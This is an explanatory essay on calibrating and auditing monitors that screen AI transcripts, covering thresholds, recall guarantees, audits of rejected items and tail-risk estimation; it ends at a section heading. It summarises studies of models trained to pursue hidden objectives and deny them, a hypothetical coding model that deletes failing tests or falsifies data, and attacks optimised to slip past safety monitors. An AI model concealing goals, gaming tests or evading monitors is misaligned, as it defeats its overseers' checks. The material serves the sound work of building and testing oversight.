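Suppose a screen scores 20 transcripts and people then read all of them. Five matter, with scores of 0.97, 0.93, 0.84, 0.66 and 0.33. The other 15 are harmless. Seven of these score 0.90, 0.78, 0.71, 0.60, 0.52, 0.47 and 0.41, and eight score below 0.30. The screen sends on every transcript that scores at or above the threshold.

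| Rule | Threshold | Sent on | False alarms | Misses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Examine five transcripts | 0.78 | 5 | 2 | 2 |
| Minimise false alarms + 3 × misses | 0.66 | 7 | 3 | 1 |
| Catch at least 90% | 0.33 | 12 | 7 | 0 |

The second rule depends on how much weight a miss gets. If a miss counts as five false alarms instead of three, this rule also gives a threshold of 0.33. The first rule is the easiest to apply because it needs only a count of transcripts and no labels.

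### What a fixed budget leaves open

McKenzie and colleagues set a fixed budget by sending a set share of conversations to a language model. A limit on false alarms works in much the same way. If harmful messages are rare, nearly everything the screen flags is a false alarm, so a limit of 1% means examiners read about 1% of the traffic.

Neither version controls recall. *Local Sparsity Enables Unsupervised LLM Safety Detection* (2026) states formally that controlling false positives does not by itself bound the false-negative rate. *PrefixGuard* (2026) reports an extreme case with a system that warns when an AI agent's task is going wrong. With thresholds set to allow at most 10% false alarms, 25 of 48 test runs produced no alerts. The system sorts the agent's progress into a limited number of risk levels, and successful tasks reached the highest level so often that flagging even that level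 would have exceeded the limit. On one benchmark, by contrast, the same rule gave a recall of 84% with 9% false alarms.

### What the Gemini weights assume

In the Gemini study, Kramár and colleagues used the second rule. They chose the threshold that minimised a weighted average of error rates on validation data, with these weights:

- 50 for false alarms on ordinary traffic;
- 5 for missed attacks;
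- 2 for false alarms on hard benign cases, such as questions about how a past cyberattack worked.

The validation data had no hard benign cases, so the weight of 2 affects the test error that the researchers used to compare monitors, but not the threshold. For the threshold, they minimised

(50 × false-alarm rate + 5 × miss rate)/55

A rise of one percentage point in the false alarm rate is therefore worthwhile only if the miss rate falls by more than ten points. Because the weights apply to rates, and ordinary traffic far outnumbers attacks, they don't imply that one false alarm is ten times as bad as one missed attack. Kramár and colleagues chose the weights partly because attacks are rare. Their other reason is that they almost never want to flag an ordinary prompt, though they accept occasionally flagging a hard benign one.

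To separate harm from rarity, let π be the share of prompts that are attacks, m the harm of one miss and f the harm of one false alarm. The expected harm per prompt is

π × m × miss rate + (1 − π) × f × false-alarm rate

This has the same minimum as the weighted average if

m/f = (5/50) × (1 − π)/π

With these weights, a miss counts as about 100 times as bad as a false alarm if one prompt in 1,000 is an attack, and about 10,000 times as bad if one in 100,000 is. A team that copies the weights for a service with a different share of attacks is therefore making a different judgement about harm, perhaps without noticing.

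Kramár and colleagues first gave misses a weight of 1. They raised it to 5 after seeing that the lower weight led to few false alarms but extremely high miss rates. They report both sets of results for the probe they selected:

| | Misses weighted 5 | Misses weighted 1 |
|---|---|---|
| False alarms on ordinary traffic | 0.7% | 0.21% |
| Missed short attacks | 8.58% | 16.71% |
| Missed attacks in very long inputs | 3.03% | 9.96% |
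| Test error of the probe | 2.64% | 0.88% |
| Test error of Gemini 2.5 Flash | 2.04% | 1.32% |

In a million short prompts, of which 1,000 are attacks, the lower weight would avoid about 4,900 false alarms but miss 81 more attacks, or about 60 false alarms avoided for each extra miss. At this share of attacks, that exchange looks good under the original weight of 1, where a miss counts as much as about 20 false alarms, but bad under the later weight of 5, where it counts as much as about 100.

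The probe's test error fell by two-thirds while its misses roughly doubled or tripled, so test errors calculated with different weights can't be compared. The weights also change which monitor looks better. Flash gives a verdict without a threshold and has the same error rates in both columns, but its test error is lower than the probe's under one set of weights and higher under the other.

If a screen's scores were accurate probabilities, a team could calculate the threshold directly. The expected loss from rejecting an item is the probability that it matters times the loss from a miss. If a miss is as bad as having to do 100 examinations, the team should examine every item with more than a 1% probability of mattering. *When to Trust the Cheap Check* (Kiyani, Noorani and colleagues, 2026) extends this to screens that can also accept items. It proves that weighing the losses from examination,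 wrong acceptance and wrong rejection leads to two thresholds, and that the team should examine the items that score between them. The proof assumes accurate probabilities. Probes often don't provide these, so McKenzie and colleagues ranked conversations by their distance from the median score rather than from 0.5.

### How many known cases a recall guarantee needs

A screen that meets a recall target on labelled examples may miss it on new ones. Tong, Feng and Li (2016), in *Neyman-Pearson (NP) Classification Algorithms and NP Receiver Operating Characteristics (NP-ROC)*, simulated 1,000 datasets of 1,000 points each. For each dataset, they chose the threshold that just kept the rate of the more serious kind of error within 5% on the sample. Only about half of these thresholds kept the true error rate below 5%, because they had no safety margin and the sample error is about as likely to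 understate the true rate as to overstate it.

The simplest margin is to allow no misses at all, as Viola and Jones did when they set their first threshold to keep every face in the validation images. How much this proves depends on the number of known positives, n. If the true false-negative rate is p, the screen catches all n with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper limit on p is the value that makes this probability 0.05:

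(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3

*Neyman-Pearson classification* (2018) gives the number of positives, n, that a team needs to certify with 95% confidence that a screen's false-negative rate is at most p: n ≥ ln 0.05/ln(1 − p). A team needs 59 positives to certify a rate of at most 5%, and 299 to certify 1%. For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so the lowest rate a team can certify with n positives is about 3/n.

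Only transcripts that matter count towards n, so a calibration set of 10,000 transcripts in which 20 matter can show, at best, that the false-negative rate is no more than 14%. In the example with 20 transcripts, the threshold of 0.33 caught all five that mattered, but with n = 5 the upper limit on its false-negative rate is 45%.

More positives also allow a higher threshold. With 59, the threshold can't be above the lowest-scoring positive, which may be a very unusual case. The calculation of Tong and colleagues covers samples with some misses, and gives these requirements at 95% confidence:

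| Misses allowed in the sample | Positives needed for 5% | Positives needed for 1% |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 59 | 299 |
| 1 | 93 | 473 |
| 2 | 124 | 628 |

The positives must be independent of one another, because 59 rewordings of one attack are closer to a single example than to 59. The team also must not have trained the screen on the positives.

A weaker guarantee needs fewer examples. Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues (2026), in *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs*, set thresholds in two ways for a monitor that reads an answer as the model writes it. One method limits the miss rate on average over all the calibration sets a team might have drawn. With n unsafe examples, of which the monitor misses a share R̂, the threshold must satisfy

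(n × R̂ + 1)/(n + 1) ≤ target

With no misses and a target of 5%, 19 examples are enough. But a team that draws one set of 19 has a 38% chance (0.95¹⁹) that its miss rate is above 5%. The other method limits that chance directly, so it needs more examples and sets a more cautious threshold. Schirmer and colleagues recommend it when a single failure would be serious and there are enough examples.

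They tested both on wrong answers to mathematics problems, and the miss rate stayed within the target. They knew of no earlier monitoring tool for language models that guaranteed a limit on this rate. But when they set a low target, false alarms became frequent. A recall guarantee doesn't limit how much is sent to the next stage, so even a useless screen can meet it by sending everything.

A better screen can meet the guarantee with fewer false alarms. In another of their tests, at a false-alarm rate of about 30%, a separate checking model caught over 90% of wrong solutions. Screening by the probabilities that the answering model assigned to its own words, which takes almost no extra compute, caught about half.

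### Learn-then-Test

Trying many thresholds and keeping the best one creates another problem, because one of them may meet the target by luck. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2021), in *Learn then Test*, deal with this by treating each threshold as a hypothesis to test:

1. List the candidate thresholds before looking at the calibration set.
2. For each one, assume that its true error rate is above the target.
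3. Calculate a p-value, which measures how surprising the calibration results would be if that assumption were true.
4. Certify thresholds whose p-values are low enough, with a correction for testing several.
5. Choose any certified threshold, such as the one that sends on the fewest items.

Here is an example with 200 known positives, a target false-negative rate of 5% and 95% confidence. The p-value is the chance of seeing this few misses if the true rate were exactly 5%:

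| Threshold | Misses | Miss rate in the sample | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0 | 0% | below 0.001 |
| 0.2 | 2 | 1% | 0.002 |
| 0.3 | 4 | 2% | 0.026 |
| 0.4 | 7 | 3.5% | 0.21 |
| 0.5 | 10 | 5% | 0.58 |

A team that looked only at the sample would choose a threshold of 0.5. The simplest correction, Bonferroni, divides the permitted error rate of 0.05 by the number of candidates, so each p-value must be at most 0.01. The highest certified threshold is then 0.2.

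Fixed-sequence testing does better because it uses the team's existing knowledge that lower thresholds miss less. It tests the thresholds from lowest to highest, each at the full 0.05 significance level, and stops at the first failure. Here it certifies 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3, and stops when 0.4 fails.

If even the lowest threshold fails, the method certifies nothing. The team then needs more positives, a looser target or a better screen.

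### Guaranteeing a budget or an accuracy

In *Calibrate-Then-Delegate*, Pona, Kazemi and colleagues (2026) applied Learn-then-Test to a cascade in which a probe sends some conversations to a language model. They used four of McKenzie and colleagues' datasets of high-stakes and ordinary conversations. In their main experiments, they certified thresholds that kept the cascade within budget, then chose the one that performed best.

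They also dropped any threshold if another sent on fewer conversations and performed at least as well. This stops the cascade from using its whole budget when extra second opinions would make the results worse. Because Pona and colleagues set the threshold in advance, the cascade can handle conversations one at a time, whereas McKenzie and colleagues had to rank a whole batch.

To check the guarantee, Pona and colleagues repeated the calibration on 500 random splits of the data, with a budget of 30% and 90% confidence. The cascade went over budget in 8.6% of the trials with a strong language model and 6.6% with a weak one, both within the permitted 10%. Dropping the inferior thresholds beforehand reduced these rates to 3.0% and 4.0%.

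A revised version of the paper also tests a guarantee of minimum accuracy, set at 80% for the strong model and 78% for the weak one. Across four kinds of probe, thresholds chosen by Learn-then-Test missed the target in 4–6% of trials. Thresholds chosen only for meeting the target on the calibration set missed it in 41–47%, close to the failure rate Tong and colleagues found. In one combination with the weak model, Learn-then-Test certified a threshold in only 18% of trials. Not certifying a threshold is correct when there is too little evidence, but a team would still need a way to decide what to do next.

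Neither guarantee is a guarantee of recall. If a share π of the items matter and the overall error rate is at most ε, then all of the errors could be misses, so the most that can be said is

false-negative rate ≤ ε/π

Half of the conversations in these datasets were high-stakes, so an accuracy of 80% guarantees only that the cascade misses no more than 40% of them. If one conversation in 100 were high-stakes, using accuracy to guarantee that the cascade misses no more than 5% of them would require an overall error of at most 0.05%. To guarantee recall, a team has to run the same test on positives alone, as in the example with 200 positives.

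### Confident errors

A team also has to choose which score the threshold applies to. McKenzie and colleagues escalated the conversations with the least certain probe scores, which misses conversations that the probe misclassifies with high confidence.

In an example from Pona and colleagues, a user asked a chatbot how to damage someone's car, and the probe gave the conversation a 0.00025 probability of being high-stakes. The queue for a second opinion from the language model put the most uncertain scores first, so this conversation ranked 100th out of 128, and a budget of 20% covered only the first 25 or so. The language model would have classified it correctly with near-certainty. Widening the range of uncertain scores enough to include it would have meant escalating 78% of the batch.

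The same rule can also waste examinations or introduce errors. The probe correctly classified a routine request about a wrist scan as low-stakes, but the request ranked 24th, so the rule escalated it to the language model, which wrongly classified it as high-stakes.

Pona and colleagues therefore trained a second probe to predict how much a second opinion would help. They define the delegation value of a conversation x with correct label y as

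v = P_model(y) − P_probe(y)

where the two terms are the probabilities that the language model and the first probe give to the correct label. For the car conversation, v is about 1.00 − 0.00 = 1. For the wrist scan it is −0.95. Nobody knows y when a new conversation arrives, so the second probe estimates v from the monitored model's activations. It predicted 1.52 for the car conversation and −0.66 for the wrist scan. With a threshold of 0.39, the cascade escalated the first and kept the probe's verdict on the second.

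This applies a result from Jitkrittum and colleagues, who proved that the best escalation rule depends on the second stage's errors as well as the first's. They found that learned rules of this kind help most when the second model is a specialist, labels are unreliable, or new data differ from the training data.

In the first version of the paper, escalating by predicted value beat escalating by uncertainty at every budget. With the strong language model, it gained up to 7 points of AUROC, the measure of ranking quality McKenzie and colleagues used, and up to 9 points of accuracy. With the weak model, it gained up to 11 points of AUROC and 19 points of accuracy, largely because the uncertainty rule kept sending conversations to a model that was worse than the probe. In the revised version, the gains at a 35% budget are smaller, at 4.0 points of AUROC and 2.8 points of accuracy.

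Part of the gain may come from better training data. The first probe was trained only on synthetic conversations, while the second was trained on labelled examples from the same four datasets used for the test. McKenzie and colleagues had already found that a few dozen such examples improve an ordinary probe. For the strong model, the second probe's predictions had a rank correlation of only 0.27 with the true values. The gains are also in ranking and accuracy, which don't measure how many more high-stakes conversations the cascade caught. Both probes could still miss a confident error of a kind absent from the second probe's training data.

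### When new cases differ from the calibration set

All the guarantees so far assume that future cases and the calibration set are drawn at random from the same pool. Karne shows that this assumption can easily fail, even for ordinary traffic. Thresholds that flagged 1% of messages in one public chat log flagged 2.0–3.6% in another. A team staffed for the first log would have had 2 to 3.6 times the expected work.

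Recall can be off by more. ModernBERT, one of the web-attack detectors, missed almost half of the path traversal attacks when its training data left them out. If a screen catches all 299 familiar attacks in a test, a team can correctly certify a false-negative rate below 1% for attacks of that kind, but not for a new kind.

One remedy is to leave each known kind of harm out of training in turn, calibrate the screen on the omitted kind, and set the threshold for the worst result. This gives a more realistic estimate for unfamiliar cases, but certifying a 5% miss rate requires about 59 positives of each kind, and a new kind may still be harder to detect than any known one. A team that moves a screen to a new setting can also collect labels there and recalibrate.

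Kiyani and colleagues offer a method that makes no assumption about future cases. Their screen scores a model's answers to problems and accepts those above an upper threshold, so a bad answer that it accepts is a miss. Answers in the middle range always get a full check, and so does a small random share of those the screen would accept or reject. Each time a full check finds a bad answer, the upper threshold moves:

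- if the screen would have accepted the answer, the threshold rises by (1 − α) × η/q;
- if not, it falls by α × η/q.

Here α is the target miss rate, η is a step size, and q is the probability that an answer with that score gets a full check. With α at 5%, a miss moves the threshold 19 times as far as a catch, so these movements cancel out when the screen accepts 5% of bad answers. Dividing by q corrects for misses that don't get a full check. If one in 20 accepted answers gets a full check, each bad answer found among them counts 20 times. When a new kind of error starts getting through, the threshold rises until the miss rate returns to its target.

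The guarantee limits the miss rate over the whole sequence, to within a margin that matters most early on, so it allows a run of misses while the threshold adjusts. Kiyani and colleagues tested the method on mathematics and puzzles, where wrong answers are common enough to provide steady feedback. Serious harms are much rarer. If one dismissed transcript in 10,000 is harmful and the team checks 1% of dismissed transcripts, it will find about one miss per million dismissed. The threshold will hardly have moved before the next new kind of harm appears.

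## How can anyone measure what a screen rejected?

A team can measure what its screen rejected by closely examining a random sample of the rejects. When the harms are rare, a useful sample can need tens of thousands of items. Researchers therefore also plant known cases, compare two screens, or estimate rare behaviour statistically, but each requires an assumption that random sampling does not.

### Verification bias

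A team that labels only the items its screen forwards will always calculate a recall of 100%, because it knows only about the relevant items the screen caught. Medical researchers call this verification bias. Cronin and Vickers (2008), in *Statistical methods to correct for verification bias in diagnostic studies are inadequate*, give the example of prostate cancer. Doctors recommend a biopsy only for men whose blood test is above a certain level, so they know little about cancer in men below it.

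*Finite-Sample Coverage Audits for High-Recall Candidate Generation* (Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari, 2026) proves that labeling more of the items a screen forwards doesn't help measure what it missed, because those items would have the same labels even if every rejected item mattered.

Begg and Greenes published a correction in 1983 for studies in which at least some rejected patients also get the definitive test. It assumes that, within each group, the unexamined patients have the disease as often as the examined ones:

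recall = T/(T + M)

- T = number forwarded × share of examined forwarded patients who have the disease
- M = number rejected × share of examined rejected patients who have the disease

In an example from Cronin and Vickers, doctors scan 500 people for cancer. The scan looks abnormal in 100 of them, and biopsies of 75 of these people find 50 cancers. Of the 400 people with normal scans, 40 have a biopsy anyway, and 5 of them have cancer. Counting only the cancers found by biopsy gives a recall of 50/55, or 91%. With the correction, the estimated number of cancers is 100 × 50/75 = 67 among people with abnormal scans (T) and 400 × 5/40 = 50 among people with normal scans (M), so recall is 67/117, or 57%.

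The assumption fails if something besides the scan influenced who had a biopsy, as *Verification problems in diagnostic accuracy studies* also describes. Suppose doctors chose the 40 because they had symptoms, and only 10 of the 400 people with normal scans had cancer. True recall would be 67/77, or 87%, and the correction would have made the scan look much worse than it is. AI evaluators face the same problem when they read the rejected transcripts that look suspicious for some other reason, such as a keyword.

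Even when the assumption holds, the result can depend on one or two cases. If the 40 biopsies had found two cancers instead of five, the corrected recall would be 77%. With one it would be 87%, and with none 100%. Cronin and Vickers found this problem in a published study of a cervical cancer test. The study reported a corrected recall of 100%, but one missed case among the patients examined would have reduced it to 70%.

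### Auditing a random sample of the rejects

Checking a random sample of the rejects makes the assumption true by design. Lawyers do this when software has picked out the documents they must hand over in a court case. They call it an elusion test. Elusion is the share of rejected documents that are relevant.

Suppose a screen processes a million transcripts and forwards 10,000, of which examiners confirm that 80 matter. The team then examines a random 3,000 of the 990,000 rejects and finds none that matter. By the zero-miss rule for setting thresholds, the team can be 95% confident that at most about 0.1% of the rejects matter. But that could still be about 990 transcripts, so recall could be as low as 80/(80 + 990), or about 7%.

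The simplest estimate from the same sample is no misses and 100% recall. Webber (2012), in *Approximate Recall Confidence Intervals*, warns that single-number estimates like this can be too high or too low by chance. A range of 7% to 100% describes the evidence much better. If one of the 3,000 sampled rejects had mattered, the estimate would have been 330 misses and 20% recall, and the lower limit of the range would have fallen to 5%.

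Proving that recall is high takes far more work, even if every reject the team examines is harmless:

| Rejects examined, all harmless | Most misses possible | Lowest possible recall |
|---|---|---|
| 3,000 | about 990 | 7% |
| 36,000 | 80 | 50% |
| 132,000 | 20 | 80% |

A screen's misses are hard to measure when relevant items are rare. Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari give an example in which a screen forwards 30,000 of 100,000 sentences. The team labels 300 rejected sentences and finds none relevant, then labels 500 forwarded sentences and finds 100 relevant. These 800 labels are enough to show that recall is at least 85%, because the screen has forwarded thousands of relevant sentences and a few hundred misses would lower recall only slightly.

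A cleverer choice of rejects can't avoid most of this cost. Let N₀ be the number of rejects, and suppose the team wants to show that fewer than m of them matter. Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari prove that, when there are no misses at all, any valid audit has to label at least

(1 − β − δ) × N₀/m

rejects on average. Here δ is the chance of wrongly certifying a bad screen, and β is the chance of failing to certify a perfect one. With both at 5%, showing that there are at most 20 misses among 990,000 rejects takes at least 42,000 labels. The bound applies even if the auditor chooses each item after seeing all the earlier labels. Interpretability researchers can sometimes save work by patching many rejected components at once, as in the random-subset diagnostic for AtP\*, but an examiner still has to read transcripts one by one.

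### What legal reviewers learned about audits

Low elusion can be misleading when few items are relevant. In the example, the audit shows that elusion is at most 0.1%. If there were 990 misses, only about 0.1% of all the transcripts would be relevant, and a screen that rejected everything would have almost the same elusion. Grossman and Cormack (2020) say in *Vetting and Validation of AI-Enabled Tools for Electronic Discovery* that elusion conveys no useful information by itself. A team has to convert it into a number of misses and compare that with the number of relevant items found.

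A 1985 experiment by Blair and Maron shows how wrong searchers can be without an audit. Lawyers and paralegals searched for documents about a train accident until they believed they had found at least 75% of the relevant ones. On average, they had found 20%. Of the documents they retrieved, 79% were relevant, which probably made the searches look more successful than they were.

The people who check a screen's decisions should not know which items it rejected. Grossman and Cormack recommend shuffling rejected and forwarded documents together before an expert labels them, because knowing where a document came from influences even a careful reviewer. Their standard sample has 400 documents chosen for production, 400 that human reviewers turned down and 1,600 that the software rejected, so it can be used to measure the errors of both the software and the reviewers. Cormack, Grossman and colleagues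 add in *Unbiased Validation of Technology-Assisted Review for eDiscovery* (2024) that recall estimates are meaningful only if the labels used to check them are independent. For example, if the same language model screens transcripts and labels the audit sample, it will probably repeat its own mistakes.

Examiners' mistakes also weaken the result. If examiners recognise only 80% of the transcripts that matter, the clean sample of 3,000 is consistent with up to about 1,240 misses instead of 990. If the team uses misses from the audit to improve its screen, it needs a new random sample to test the improved version, because the team used the old one to design that version.

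### Sampling more heavily just below the threshold

If most misses score just below the threshold, a team can find more of them by sampling that region more heavily. It then has to weight each miss by one divided by its chance of being examined.

Suppose 40,000 of the 990,000 rejects score just below the threshold, and this group contains 90 of the 100 misses. The other 10 are among the remaining 950,000 rejects. A random sample of 3,000 rejects has about a 74% chance of containing none of the 100. If the team instead sampled 2,000 of the 40,000 and 1,000 of the rest, it would expect to find four or five misses near the threshold. Each would count as 20, because the team examined one in 20 rejects in that group, giving an estimate of about 90 misses.

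The same plan does badly if the screen gives low scores to the items it wrongly rejects. If all 100 misses are among the 950,000 low-scoring rejects, the team has a 90% chance of finding none of them, compared with 74% for the simple random sample. If the team finds no misses in its sample of 1,000 low-scoring rejects, there could still be about 2,840 in that group, almost three times as many as there could be among all the rejects if the simple random sample found none.

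The method gives a better estimate when the screen's scores help predict its errors, but they often don't for the worst ones. For example, the hand-written rules for web attacks gave most login-bypass attacks a score of zero. A team that samples near the threshold should therefore also take a substantial random sample of the rest. If it examines none of the lowest-scoring rejects, weighting can't make up for the missing information.

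### Planting known cases

A team can also add cases that it knows matter and count how many the screen catches. By the zero-miss rule, catching all of 59 planted cases certifies a recall of at least 95% on cases like these, while showing the same from random rejects could take hundreds of thousands of labels. This shortcut works only if the planted cases resemble natural ones.

Researchers have planted faults in whole models to test auditors. In a 2025 auditing game at Anthropic, Marks and colleagues trained a model to pursue a hidden objective, which was to earn high scores from the systems that rated it during training. Four teams investigated the model without knowing the objective, and three discovered it. The team that failed had no access to the model's weights or training data. Four teams and one model are too few to estimate a detection rate reliably, since three successes in four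 are consistent with a true rate anywhere from 19% to 99%.

AuditBench provides many more trials. Sheshadri and colleagues gave each of its 56 models one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattery or secret loyalty to a country. They planted each behaviour in two ways, by training on conversations that demonstrate it or on documents that describe it. They then trained the models not to admit to the behaviour, also in two ways, so there are four models for each behaviour.

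The auditor was an agent running on Claude Haiku 4.5, which investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools. It could make ten guesses per investigation, and Sheshadri and colleagues counted a success if any of them was right:

| Tools | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Ordinary chat | 35.5% |
| Chat and Petri transcripts | 30.9% |
| Chat and steering towards honesty | 22.3% |
| Chat and a helper model that writes varied text for the target to continue | 58.0% |

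Even the best set of tools missed the behaviour in more than 40% of investigations. Results also differed widely between behaviours, which the averages don't show. In 41 of 64 investigations with Petri transcripts, the agent discovered that a model deferred too much to users, compared with 17 with chat alone. For a behaviour involving animal welfare, it succeeded in only 37 investigations with the transcripts, compared with 60 with chat alone. A team that had planted only one of these behaviours would have drawn the wrong conclusion about which tools were better.

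The way researchers planted a behaviour affected the success rate as much as the tools did. On models trained on documents, the helper model raised the success rate to 87% or 83%, depending on how the researchers had trained the models not to confess. The overall rate of 58% implies a rate of only about 31% on models trained on demonstrations, although both groups had the same 14 behaviours.

This makes it hard to know the success rate on natural faults. They could be easier to find, because many models don't hide them, whereas Sheshadri and colleagues trained theirs to. They could also be harder to find, because the agent knew each model had a planted behaviour, while a real auditor doesn't know whether there is anything to find. The researchers had also confirmed that every model showed its behaviour more strongly than the original model did, but a natural fault may be weaker or appear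 only in situations nobody has tested. AuditBench is therefore better for comparing tools than for estimating how many faults a real audit misses.

Researchers can plant a known circuit by building a small network from a program they wrote. They then know exactly which components matter and can measure a gradient-based screen's recall. But such a network may be much simpler than a trained language model, with fewer of the backup components and cancelling effects that cause these screens to fail.

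### Estimating misses from the overlap of two screens

Ecologists estimate the number of fish in a lake by catching some, marking and releasing them, and seeing how many marked fish turn up in a second catch. This is called capture-recapture. The equivalent for two screens is to run both on the same transcripts and count the relevant ones that each finds. If screen A finds n₁, screen B finds n₂, and both find k of the same ones, the estimated total is

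N = n₁ × n₂/k

Suppose screen A finds 80 relevant transcripts, screen B finds 60, and 48 are on both lists. B found 48 of A's 80, or 60%. If B finds 60% of all relevant transcripts, the total is 60/0.6 = 100. Together, the screens found 80 + 60 − 48 = 92, so they missed about 8.

This works only if B is just as likely to find a transcript that A missed as one that A found. Two screens with the same blind spot break this assumption. Suppose there really are 100 relevant transcripts and B catches only two of the 20 that A missed:

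| | Independent screens | Shared blind spot |
|---|---|---|
| Found by A | 80 | 80 |
| Found by B | 60 | 60 |
| Found by both | 48 | 58 |
| Estimated total | 100 | 83 |
| Estimated misses of both | 8 | 1 |
| Real misses of both | 8 | 18 |

When two screens share a blind spot, they agree more than independent screens would, which lowers the estimate of what they missed. This is a serious problem when both screens are language models, because their errors are often strongly correlated. The estimate can also be too high if the screens specialise in different kinds of harm, because they then overlap less than independent screens would.

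Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari express the joint miss rate exactly. If γ₁ is A's recall and γ₂ is the share of A's misses that B catches, then the two screens together miss

(1 − γ₁) × (1 − γ₂)

of the relevant items. In the example with the shared blind spot, this is 0.20 × 0.90, or 18%. Using B's overall recall of 60% instead would give 8%. But a team can't measure γ₂ from the cases the screens found. It needs a sample drawn from all relevant items, including those that neither screen flagged.

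Grossman and Cormack compare two document reviews by having an expert label samples from all four groups of documents (those selected by both reviews, only the first, only the second, or neither). The labels provide evidence about what each review missed, so the method doesn't have to assume that the two reviews are independent. For rare harms, however, the documents that both reviews rejected would require as many labels as any other audit of rejects.

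### Behaviours too rare to appear in a test

An audit of rejects can't find behaviour that never occurred in testing, and some behaviours appear only after thousands of attempts. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) gave five models 313 harmful requests. When Llama-3.1-8B answered each request once, always choosing the most likely next word, it gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of them. It gave at least one harmful answer to 74% when it answered each 10,000 times with normal randomness. For Olmo-3-7B, the share rose from 0.3% to 17.9%.

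One way to predict rare failures is to extrapolate from the riskiest prompts in a test. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, first estimate the probability p that each prompt produces the behaviour. They convert it to a score,

ψ = −ln(−ln p)

and take the ten prompts with the highest scores. Statistical theory about extreme values suggests that ψ should rise in a straight line with the logarithm of the number of prompts, so they fit a line to the ten scores and extend it.

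For example, suppose the riskiest prompt in 100 typically has p = 0.0001 and the riskiest in 1,000 has p = 0.001. This tenfold increase in prompts lowers −ln p by a quarter, from 9.2 to 6.9. Two more tenfold increases at the same rate lower it to 3.9, so the riskiest prompt in 100,000 should have p of about 0.02.

Jones and colleagues used 100 to 1,000 requests for dangerous chemical and biological information to forecast the worst result among 10,000 to 90,000 such requests. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the real value 72% of the time. It was too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a curve to all the prompts. Errors of this size are acceptable for an early warning, but not for proving that a model is safe.

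The method assumes that test prompts and real prompts come from the same distribution, so it can't predict what happens when users start asking for something new. The forecast also depends on only ten prompts, which might be unusual by chance. Most of the experiments measured the probability of one particular harmful sentence or keyword, because estimating the probability of any harmful answer would have taken too many samples.

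Angell and colleagues reduce that cost with importance sampling. They use steering to create a less safe version of the model, collect its answers and give each harmful one the weight

w = probability of the answer from the original model/probability from the less safe version

Adding up the weights of the harmful answers and dividing by the total number of answers sampled gives an estimate of the original model's rate of harmful answers. Suppose the less safe version gives a certain harmful answer 20% of the time and the original gives it 0.01% of the time. In 1,000 samples from the less safe version, the answer appears about 200 times, each with a weight of 0.0005. These weights add up to about 0.1, and dividing by 1,000 gives about 0.01%, which matches the original model's rate.

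The method matched the results of ordinary sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer samples. It could estimate probabilities of around one in 10,000 from 500 answers, whereas 500 ordinary answers would usually contain no harmful ones. Angell and colleagues checked the method against 10,000 ordinary samples per request but left out requests with no harmful answers, so the check provides little evidence that much smaller estimates are accurate.

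The estimated risk also depended heavily on wording. Angell and colleagues had another model rewrite each request 25 times without trying to make it more effective. For one request to Phi-4, the estimated probability of a harmful answer was about one in a million with the original wording and 19% with the riskiest new one. A low estimate for one prompt therefore doesn't mean that the model is safe when people word the same request differently. The researchers could use estimates for 30% of the reworded requests to predict the worst risk among the other 70% quite accurately, but both groups came from the same rewriting process.

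Researchers can also mix the original model with a less safe variant and extrapolate from the mixtures. At each step, a language model gives every possible next token a score. The mixture uses

mixed score = α × original score + (1 − α) × variant's score

so α = 1 is the original model and α = 0 is the variant. In experiments with Qwen 3 4B, a small open model, the logarithm of the rate of harmful answers fell roughly in a straight line as α rose, once the rate was below 50%. If the rate is 30% at α = 0.4, 3% at 0.6 and 0.3% at 0.8, extending the line gives 0.03% for the original model.

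Interpolation needed up to 30 times fewer samples than ordinary sampling. The test used requests that the model had refused 100 times in a row, and measured how well each method separated those the model would answer at least once in 100,000 tries from those it would never answer. The reduction therefore applies to ranking requests by risk, and accurately estimating how often the model answers each request might take more samples. Interpolation also beat importance sampling in this test, but the importance sampling lacked the tuning that Angell and colleagues use to keep the less safe version of the model close to the original.

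Interpolation assumes that the straight line continues all the way to the original model, a pattern that has been observed but has no theory behind it. Importance sampling doesn't need this assumption, but the less safe version must be able to produce every harmful answer the original can. Angell and colleagues ensure this by mixing in some of the original model. They also need access to the model's weights and a judge that recognises the harmful answers.

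Interpolation and importance sampling can both give estimates that are too low if the model and its less safe variant fail in different ways. Suppose a coding model deletes a failing test once in 100,000 tasks and falsifies data once in a million, while its less safe variant often falsifies data but almost never deletes tests. Interpolation would follow the rate of falsified data and predict about one failure in a million tasks, less than a tenth of the real rate. Importance sampling would be right on average, but most runs of a few hundred samples would contain no deleted tests and would give the same low estimate.

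## What happens when those being screened know the screen?

A screen's recall can fall sharply once people or models adapt to it. Teams usually miss this loss because they measure recall on cases that nobody has changed in response to the screen. *UK Institute Finds AI Safety Monitors Missed Up to 23% of Attacks* (Faisal, 2026) reports a study in which one monitor missed at most 0.5% of sabotage attempts in standard tests but up to 23% after researchers optimised the attempts.

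### Strategic classification

In *Strategic Classification*, Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues (2015) model the problem as a game between two players, Jury and Contestant. Jury designs a classifier. Contestant knows how it works and can, with some effort, change an input before Jury classifies it. Jury wants to classify the original input correctly, while Contestant wants a favourable result without too much effort. A classifier that did well on past inputs can fail in this game because Contestant's changes shift the distribution of inputs.

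Suppose a screen scores transcripts from 0 to 1 and sends everything at 0.5 or above for closer examination. Suppose also that anyone with something to hide finds it worthwhile to lower a score by up to 0.2. Harmful transcripts that would have scored between 0.5 and 0.7 now score just under 0.5, and the screen misses them all. The team can recover them by lowering the threshold to 0.3, but it must then also examine every harmless transcript between 0.3 and 0.5.

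The right margin depends on how much effort evasion takes, which safeguards can change. The UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* reports that the time expert testers needed to find a general way around a model's safety rules rose roughly 40-fold between model generations, from minutes to several hours, although every system they tested was still vulnerable.

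### A fixed threshold against random checks

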